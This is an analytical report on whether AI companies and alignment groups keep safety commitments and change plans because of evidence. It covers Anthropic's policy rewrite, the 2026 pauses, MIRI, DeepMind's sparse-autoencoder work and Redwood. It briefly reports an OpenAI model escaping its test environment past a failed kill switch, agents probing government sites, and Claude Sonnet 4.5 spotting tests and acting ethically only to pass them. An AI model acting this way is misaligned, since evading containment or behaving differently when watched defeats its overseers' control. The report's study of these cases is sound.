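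Under the July wording, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or progress could run at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of automation, and look likely to speed up further. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a year's progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, it would now be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

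Outsiders now have one relevant measurement. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought much of the increase in speed came from AI's help. The estimate is close to the threshold but doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, because METR looked at a narrower set of abilities and used a different baseline. Even if Anthropic had crossed it, it would have to delay only if one of the two situations also applied.

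### Did Anthropic learn something, or escape a promise?

The case that Anthropic learned from evidence is strong for its thresholds. It had run the tests, found that they couldn't settle the question, and said so. It could instead have formally kept its promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. GovAI welcomed the extra transparency and thought honesty was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. But it noted that most of the new information would come from Anthropic itself, and worried that other companies might weaken their commitments in response.

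Unclear thresholds explain why Anthropic gave up fixed lists of safeguards, but not why it gave up the promise to pause. It could have promised to pause whenever it couldn't make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic now recommends that standard to the industry, and applying it doesn't require anyone to identify exactly when a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic gave a different reason for dropping the promise. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", and anyone could have made the same argument in 2023.

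Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't achieve the hardest safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed them. Governments had not provided that help since 2023, so an important assumption in Anthropic's theory of change had failed. Under the original policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't get the safeguards it needed, but it responded to the failed assumption by removing that requirement.

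On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy containing that threshold. Either explanation would lead us to expect this timing, because as a company nears a threshold, it discovers that its tests are inadequate, and its promise also starts to look burdensome.

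Defenders of Anthropic's position say that a promise to stop even if rivals continue would make the world more dangerous. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post about Amodei's essay, argued that if things have, say, an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and only 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic would make matters worse by dropping out.

That conclusion assumes that stopping has no effect on anyone else. Suppose instead that there is a probability *q* that Anthropic's stopping would lead to a general slowdown, and that things would then have a 95 per cent chance of going well. Stopping is the better choice if

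0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which is true if *q* is above about 57 per cent. Most people would put it lower. But the answer depends heavily on the two starting figures, and people who think Anthropic is no safer than its rivals would reject them. If both figures were 60 per cent, any chance of a general slowdown would favour stopping.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attacks the race to the top on similar grounds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic pulls other companies into two races at once, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. If the safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate, that is a bad trade. He also says that Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing against its own interests and sometimes hasn't, and that in some cases outside pressure forced its decisions in ways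 that aren't obvious.

An outsider could look for evidence that the two explanations don't share:

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests escape | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement | Anthropic repairs the criterion | Anthropic removes the consequence | It did some of each |
| Internal forecasts from before the change | Staff did not expect the old policy to delay a model | Staff expected it to delay a particular model | Nothing |
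| Later behaviour | Anthropic still accepts costly delays | It finds a reason to continue each time | It delayed a model in November 2026 |
| Direction of later changes | Some make stopping more likely | All make it less likely | Mixed, and mostly about disclosure |

Outsiders don't have the forecasts, which would be the most useful evidence. From the public record, Anthropic seems to have learned that its thresholds were too vague to work and that governments weren't going to help, and then used those lessons to justify giving up a promise that was about to become much harder to keep. It did this openly and before the promise had forced a pause. The ASL-3 episode shows that the company will keep an if-then commitment when the burden is reasonable, as it reported, but nobody has seen what it would do if the burden were heavy.

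Anthropic could also have made the rewrite harder by requiring a six-month wait between publishing a change that weakened the policy and putting it into effect. That would have stopped the company from dropping a promise just as it was about to apply. Currently, the board can approve a new version in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic only has to publish it by the day it takes effect.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

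In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

The company published a framework for testing dangerous abilities later, as did Google DeepMind. This table compares the charter with the versions of those frameworks from 2025:

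| Part | OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | A careful rival is close to building AGI | A model gains a severe dangerous ability | A model reaches a "critical capability level" |
| Threshold | Perhaps an even chance within two years | Described in words as "High" or "Critical" | Described in words for each danger |
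| Decider | Not named | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Action | Stop competing and assist | At "High", no release without safeguards. At "Critical", halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | No release without an approved safety case |
| Let-out | Details to be agreed case by case | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other organisations do the same |

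The charter says clearly what OpenAI would do, and doing it would be an enormous sacrifice, but the condition that triggers it is weak. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both careful enough and close enough to success, and a company can always find a reason to doubt a competitor's values. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause. A donor could make the condition testable by asking OpenAI which competitors it considers value-aligned today, and what would change that assessment.

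Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements in response to a rival only if it confirms that the risks have really changed, announces publicly that it is relaxing them, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions to its own exception. OpenAI's conditions may be out of date, because Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

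All three companies therefore had some exception for careless rivals by the spring of 2025. Anthropic added its exception first, in the October 2024 footnote, and the others followed within about six months. If Anthropic's example encouraged competitors to adopt safety policies, it may also have encouraged them to adopt exceptions, though the order of events is no stronger evidence for the second claim than for the first. That order does mean that version 3.0 brought Anthropic closer to what its competitors were already doing.

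### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026. These are the main cases:

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Published criterion it cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | None |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A research model had got out of a restricted training environment | None |
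| 28 September | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | None |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | None |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models | Its safeguards had to keep up with the pace of development | None |

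Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. OpenAI paused training again weeks later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked this second pause to agents that had probed government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the company's own incident report gave a separate cause. On 20 September, an internal research model had found a gap in the system controlling which internet addresses it could look up, and OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

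The failed switch matters for every policy in this section because each one assumes that a company that decides to stop can do so. OpenAI reported in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a central system could now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An outsider who reads an exit criterion should also ask when the organisation last tested its ability to stop.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This condition for restarting contains nothing an outsider could observe. The pause lasted eleven days, and outsiders could not have said beforehand whether it should last three days or three months.

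On 28 September, three days before the pause ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a better rule, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still writing the framework then. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. Like Evidence Action, OpenAI wrote its criterion after events had shown it needed one. The criterion therefore can't explain the September pause, but outsiders can hold OpenAI to it next time.

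Anthropic's delay is different because no incident came before it. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had, and would extend the delay beyond six weeks if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic hasn't published that standard, so outsiders will learn in January whether the company is satisfied but won't be able to judge whether it should be. Its policy allowed the delay but didn't require it. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in cases its competitor clauses don't cover, and by July Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

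*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the release pause on the same day. The pause has the same weakness, because Anthropic itself will decide when its safeguards have caught up.

The public statements therefore suggest that all five pauses were discretionary. Discretion let OpenAI respond to an escape that no policy had described, and let Anthropic act before anything went wrong. But outsiders can learn little from a discretionary pause about whether an organisation will pause again, because the same executives can decide differently when a competitor is closer or they have less money.

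Amodei's essay also contains a broader promise to stop. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The action is clear, but the condition is a belief held by the people who would have to stop. It matters a lot whose belief counts. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), for example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and that companies should pause their AI research as soon as possible.

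One promise Anthropic made in November comes close to a complete exit criterion. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The promise specifies the period and the action exactly, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and calls the rule an experiment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the period hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the rule would add at most 84 days.

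### How could an outsider tell that a pause was real?

A company could announce a pause in work it had not planned to do then anyway. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training on some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages regardless. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a deception that large. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported in September that Sam Altman was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, at a time when OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage may have given OpenAI a second motive for a pause.

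How much an organisation gives up by pausing is some evidence of its sincerity. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race this close. But Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research throughout. Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed. Anthropic also had something to gain from being seen to slow down, because it was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

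To tell whether the pause was real, an outsider would need to see the training schedule from before the decision and the records of how the computers were used afterwards. The pause was real if the schedule had a large training run starting in November and the computers meant for that run were used for safety work or stood idle until January. A company could let an auditor confirm both facts without revealing anything about the model.

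## Have alignment organisations changed their plans because of evidence?

Some alignment organisations have changed their plans because of evidence. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on a popular method after a much simpler one outperformed it. In 2022 the nonprofit Redwood Research admitted that a project had fallen well short of its goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up its main research programme in 2020, but it had kept the work private, so outsiders cannot check its reasons.

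### A test for evidence-based revision

An organisation can describe almost any change of plan as learning. An outsider has good reason to believe the description if four things are true:

- The organisation had published the claim or plan before the evidence came in.
- A result bore on the claim, meaning that the result was less likely if the claim was true.
- The organisation cited that result when it changed course.
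- People or money moved.

An organisation can misremember what it used to believe if it didn't publish it at the time. If it says it changed its plans but nobody moved to other work, it may have changed only how it describes what it does.

A change can meet all four conditions and still have another cause. The outsider should check whether funding fell, whether important staff had already left, and whether similar organisations were making the same change without having seen the result. For example, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team just after both its leaders left, so their departures are an obvious explanation. A change that makes things easier for the organisation, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, also needs more scrutiny.

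Five changes of plan compare like this:

| Change | Public claim beforehand | Result that bore on it | Result cited | People or money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI gives up its main research, 2020 | Partly. It published aims but no milestones | Outsiders can't tell | Only slow progress | Yes |
| MIRI turns to policy, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's team cuts back on sparse autoencoders, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
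| The same team gives up on full reverse-engineering, December 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Redwood revises its claims about adversarial training, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the result may not be the only reason |

### MIRI's private research

MIRI spent the years after 2013 mostly on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 its leaders became more worried that AI smarter than people might arrive fairly soon, and they started a second programme that needed more engineering. They hoped to find a way to build AI whose workings people could understand from the start, without relying on the training methods behind today's neural networks.

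MIRI called its general approach "deconfusion". Its leaders thought researchers did not yet understand ideas such as "optimisation" well enough to state the alignment problem precisely. They thought that if MIRI could clear up this confusion, other people could build on the resulting theory, as physicists built on Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of this research would stay private unless MIRI explicitly decided to release it. Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave several reasons, including that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time away from research. He also wrote that some insights might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe, and he thought it was very hard to tell in advance which ones would.

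Soares illustrated the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, so it makes computing safer without making it faster. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could safely publish ideas like interval arithmetic, but might regret publishing ideas like probability theory.

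Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Some had reported avoiding lines of thought because they might have to work out whether an idea was dangerous before sharing it. They said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. These reports show how the policy felt to the researchers, but not whether it helped them make more progress.

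People noticed a drawback to the policy at the time. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Outsiders learned something about those consequences because MIRI had been scoring its own predictions in public.

Scott Garrabrant, who led its mathematical research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in 2018 in each of five areas. On this scale, 1 means limited progress and 3 means modest progress:

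| Area | Predicted | Garrabrant's later score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an AI can model a world that it is part of | 3 | 1 |
| How to delegate safely to a more capable AI | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep the parts of an AI working towards its goal | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three areas fell short of MIRI's predictions and none exceeded them. This doesn't clearly show that the research went worse than planned, because MIRI said that more of the year's work had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. MIRI also said that the scores were not meant to measure its overall progress. Because of the secrecy, it couldn't foresee what it would publish in 2019, so it stopped making these predictions.

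### What outsiders could learn from the failure

In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on the private research as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. A year later it still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published a statement from Soares that the research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

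Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Evaluators in Bangladesh could tell poor implementation from a wrong theory because they had data on each step, but outsiders had no comparable record of what MIRI's team had tried or where it got stuck.

More openness might not have settled the question, since Soares couldn't answer it even with full access. But it would have let other researchers look for mistakes, try the work themselves, or avoid repeating it. Outside experts had assessed some of MIRI's papers in 2016, before MIRI made most of its research private.

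Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the research and others started new experiments. A shortage of money does not explain these changes well, because MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and decided not to hold a winter fundraiser. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, above its original estimate, partly because it relocated staff during the pandemic.

The statement describes the departures as a result of the change, which counts against the idea that they caused it. The pandemic may have affected the timing. MIRI wrote that researchers living together in rural areas were getting feedback sooner and changing direction more often, and called this their biggest change. Soares also thought the work was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive, so a change in that forecast could have made the same rate of progress look inadequate.

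Like other admissions of failure, MIRI's is believable, and its leaders probably had lost hope. It is much harder to tell whether they were right to lose it. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

MIRI could have kept its ideas private and still given outsiders more to check. It could have left a list of dated milestones with someone its donors trusted, who would later report how many MIRI had met. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could also have read the research and published an opinion on why it failed. Both would have taken some of the time MIRI was trying to save, but far less than writing up every result.

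### MIRI's turn to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. This reversed its position from 2018, when it wrote that it was not trying to influence the wider field and that its comparative advantage was in research rather than outreach.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the reversal. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

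Outsiders can check much of the evidence for the second reason. MIRI pointed to the reception of an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in 2023. It also pointed to a public statement that year in which the heads of the leading AI companies joined hundreds of scientists in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's leaders had not expected this much interest.

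This is good evidence that politicians had become more willing to listen, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to stop AI development, which is a later and harder step. MIRI acknowledged that its policy work seemed very unlikely to succeed, and said it chose this work because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

The evidence for the first reason is harder to judge. MIRI said that OpenAI's new models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made them think there was less time left. Anyone could use those models. But many alignment researchers would dispute MIRI's judgement that they were mostly avoiding the central difficulties.

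MIRI's change of strategy has other possible explanations. Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive when the strategy changed, and a new leader often wants a new plan. MIRI had also lacked a main research programme since 2020. Public discussion of AI risk grew in 2023, so MIRI may partly have followed a fashion, but the growing interest was also evidence for the new strategy, because a campaign to persuade governments has a better chance when more people are interested.

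Funding again explains little of the change. MIRI (2024) said in its end-of-year update that it had enough in reserve for about two years but was unsure about funding after that. The January announcement of the new strategy included a dissent from a staff member who thought that MIRI's main strength in the longer term was still research.

MIRI now writes on its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency" and that its priority is to tell the world about the danger. It has said less about how it will know whether the new strategy is working. When it raised money in late 2025, it said it was too early to assess confidently the impact of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reported that members of Congress had called the book valuable, and it planned to hire someone to measure which kinds of communication worked.

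A potential donor then asked on an online forum which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the book and the older mathematical research felt like clear successes. The employee said a large research push around 2020 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought MIRI's private estimates of a project's chances of success were fairly accurate, but couldn't offer comparisons that would help an outsider judge its next projects.

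The employee also said that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less money. The answer is candid, and some donors will accept the terms. But MIRI could publish its estimates before each project starts, as Garrabrant once did. This would support the claim about accurate estimates without limiting MIRI's freedom.

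### Google DeepMind tests its own method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its plans after an experiment on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can understand. Outsiders can read about the experiment in detail.

As a language model reads text, it represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. Each number usually helps represent many ideas, so examining the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to describe each list as a combination of a few features from a very large collection, and to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Researchers hoped each feature would match one recognisable concept, such as danger or a question mark.

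In April 2024 Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to study them further. Researchers usually judged the method by how accurately it could rebuild a model's internal activations from a small number of features, but nobody knew how accurate it had to be to be useful.

The team therefore chose the practical task of detecting when a user wants a model to do something harmful. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how sparse autoencoders compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train directly on the model's internal numbers using labelled examples.

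The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, then checked them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 that differed from the training data. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Four jailbreaks were used for training and two others for testing. The team also disguised some harmful-looking prompts as harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to put the text in capital letters.

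The researchers had expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the autoencoder on new ones. They reasoned that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one:

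| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Almost perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the numbers the autoencoder rebuilt | About 0.002 below the ordinary probe | About 0.04 to 0.05 below the ordinary probe |

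The last row suggests that the autoencoder was losing information the classifier needed. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. The team had used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and then removed this difference from the data. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks and done worse on new prompts. However, the team thought they might have found the problem with simpler methods if they had spent more time on it.

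They also became less sure that their prediction had been right to begin with. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might lose. A failed prediction can mean that the method is bad or that the prediction didn't follow from the theory, and this experiment can't fully distinguish between the two.

Smith and colleagues said their result alone was not enough to make them change direction. They also cited three other groups that had found poor results on different tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could match several of the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that the team's results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post.

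A rough calculation shows why several failures can matter when one does not. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that sparse autoencoders will transform interpretability. They might do worse than a simpler method on 30 per cent of tasks if they will transform the field, and on 80 per cent if they won't. One such failure should lower the outsider's estimate from 50 to about 27 per cent, and four independent failures should lower it to about 2 per cent. The real studies were weaker evidence than four independent failures because they were not fully independent. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

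The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and moved to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept the method as one tool among several, and in December 2025 it announced a new public collection of such tools, Gemma Scope 2. This fits the team's own description of the change as a cut in investment rather than a complete exit.

None of the usual rival explanations fits the March decision very well. The same people stayed to do different work, and there is no sign that they had lost funding. Doubts about the method were spreading, so fashion may have played a part, but those doubts were spreading partly because of these results. The decision passes all four parts of the test.

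### Giving up on full reverse-engineering

In December 2025 the team announced a much broader change. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team has given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and will work directly on problems that matter for safety. It will measure its progress with practical tests, as in the autoencoder experiment.

The team gave three main reasons: progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing, existing techniques worked poorly on the long chains of reasoning in newer models, and those models now showed behaviour worth studying directly. It also wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have learned faster by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks from the start.

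Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

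This is useful evidence for a link in the interpretability team's chain from the start of this report, because by looking inside the model, the researchers found something that ordinary tests had missed. They did this without understanding most of what the model was doing. Suppressing the pattern might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though Google DeepMind's team considered this unlikely.

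The December change is less closely tied to a result than the March one. Sparse autoencoders are only one possible route to full understanding, so their failure on some tasks can't show that the goal is out of reach. The team said its strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to have more impact, and added that it drew on lessons from many projects. Outsiders can't check those lessons as easily as they can check a table of scores.

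The team might also have been under pressure to produce something useful because it is inside a large company, although its members say they have a lot of freedom and made the change because they think it is best. They also give weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years. Someone who expected it to take fifty years could accept all their evidence and still prefer slower research.

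The most ambitious researchers have not accepted the team's conclusion. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such reports are "greatly exaggerated". He argues that the field keeps finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of the circuits inside models, and that understanding how a model works makes it much easier to find out what is going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side has understood something important and missed something else.

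Google DeepMind's team and Gao disagree partly about what should count as progress. The team wants to judge ambitious research by whether it helps with practical tasks now. If Gao is right, much of the benefit may come only after researchers understand much more, so poor results on today's tasks are weaker evidence against the approach.

Future results could settle another of their disagreements. Gao's examples of progress include models trained to have fewer internal connections, which makes their circuits easier to follow. Google DeepMind's team accepts that work on models built to be easy to understand has progressed, but sees no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models. If someone built one of the most capable models this way at close to the normal cost, that would count strongly against the team's decision. Gao's case would be weaker if the extra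 cost stayed very high for several years.

### Redwood corrects its own account

In 2021 the nonprofit Redwood Research announced an unusually clear goal. It would try to make a language model that never continued a story by describing someone being injured, without making the writing much worse. The injuries stood in for catastrophes that a more powerful AI might cause, where even one failure could be too many.

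The team trained a second model to filter out injuries, then used adversarial training, in which people look for examples that fool a system and researchers train the system on them. If this could make failures extremely rare, developers might use a similar method to keep a powerful AI from ever taking a disastrous action.

Redwood's 2022 paper reported that the training made the filter harder to fool. People hired to attack it needed 44 minutes to find a failure, up from 20. With a software tool, they needed 26 minutes, up from 13. The post announcing these results presented them as progress towards safer AI.

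A few months later, Redwood published a much less positive retrospective. The team had fallen well short of its goal, a filter with no failures that anyone could find. It could still find failures by checking random examples, and adversarial training had not made those failures less common. Redwood also added a note to its earlier post saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

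Redwood had changed its stated interpretation of the paper's measurements, but the measurements were the same. Doubling the time it takes to find a failure is an improvement, but it falls far short of a system that never fails. Outsiders could have noticed this gap before the retrospective by comparing the paper with the goal Redwood announced in 2021.

Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training doesn't work, because its own choices during training might explain the poor result. Like Soares, the team couldn't tell whether the theory was wrong or had been carried out badly. But it published its methods and results, so other researchers could form their own view and try again with better choices.

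Redwood later moved on to other approaches to AI safety. The result probably contributed to that decision, but a small research group also has to choose something new whenever a project ends. So there is stronger evidence that the result led Redwood to revise its claims than that it led Redwood to revise its whole strategy.

### Safeguarded AI

A public programme may need to revise its plan because of someone else's results. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Under the original plan, experts would write a mathematical description of a real-world system, such as an electricity grid, and of what would count as safe. An AI would then propose how to run the system and prove that its proposal met the safety requirements, and a separate program would check the proof.

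ARIA divided the work into building the mathematical tools, developing AI that could use them, and trying the approach on real problems. The second part depends heavily on what AI companies do. If ordinary commercial models become good at writing mathematical proofs, a public agency has less reason to pay for a specialised model and more reason to spend the money on the tools.

An outsider who sees ARIA change the balance between these parts should find the result it cites, check when that result appeared, and ask whether the agency's budget or the programme's leadership had changed first. Better commercial models would be a good reason to stop building a specialised one, but they would not show that the rest of the theory works. A proof would still protect people only if the mathematical description matched the real electricity grid.

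### The plans that nobody writes about

We know about the changes at MIRI, Google DeepMind and Redwood because the organisations chose to explain them. One long-standing critic of interpretability research thanked Google DeepMind's team for its December post, saying "most people pivot quietly". The critic also thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years, so a public retrospective doesn't show that an organisation changed its mind quickly enough.

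The table at the start of this section covers only organisations that wrote retrospectives, and these are probably more willing than average to admit mistakes. Some others will have dropped a failing project without saying so, and some will have carried on with one despite bad results. The table includes neither group, so we can't use it to estimate how often alignment organisations respond to evidence.

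Even when an organisation writes a candid retrospective, it knows how the project ended and chooses which results to mention. Google DeepMind's and Redwood's accounts are more useful than MIRI's mainly because readers can compare them with earlier plans and published data.

Researchers could get a fairer sample by starting with plans instead of retrospectives, much as the study of American cities started with trials rather than the changes cities had made. For example, someone could take the agendas listed in Arb Research's 2025 review, check in 2027 which ones had lost their staff or funding, and count how many of those had published a reason.

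## What have outside reviewers managed to check?

Outside reviewers have read alignment organisations' papers, tracked their trainees, graded their policies and, since late 2026, worked inside two AI companies. They could often tell whether an organisation did good work. Nobody has yet shown that an organisation's work makes a catastrophe less likely, although one funder asked experts directly whether it does.

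### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It was considering about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. But MIRI worked outside academia on problems that didn't belong to any one subject, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the results.

MIRI picked five pieces of work from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and one was a result that nobody had written up. Four were about how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about programs like itself. The foundation asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute.

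Four technical advisers took part, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four written pieces. The foundation also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran its AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and whether it would make AI safer. Dewey and one of the advisers reviewed the fifth result after MIRI presented it to them in person. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

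The reviewers asked how relevant MIRI's research was and how much progress it had made. Most of the advisers did not think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The reviewers mostly found the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper was a clear exception, and the draft got very mixed reviews. The foundation summed up the advisers' view by comparing the five pieces to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

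Even so, the review was unusually thorough. The foundation published anonymous versions of most reviews of the three finished papers, so readers could see some of the evidence behind the verdict. The page announcing the grant gave only the main conclusions, and the foundation promised to publish its detailed reasoning about the agenda later.

### Was the verdict fair?

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict was weak evidence about the research. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if MIRI had made substantial progress, and 95 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that MIRI had made such progress should lower that only to about 46 per cent after reading the reviews.

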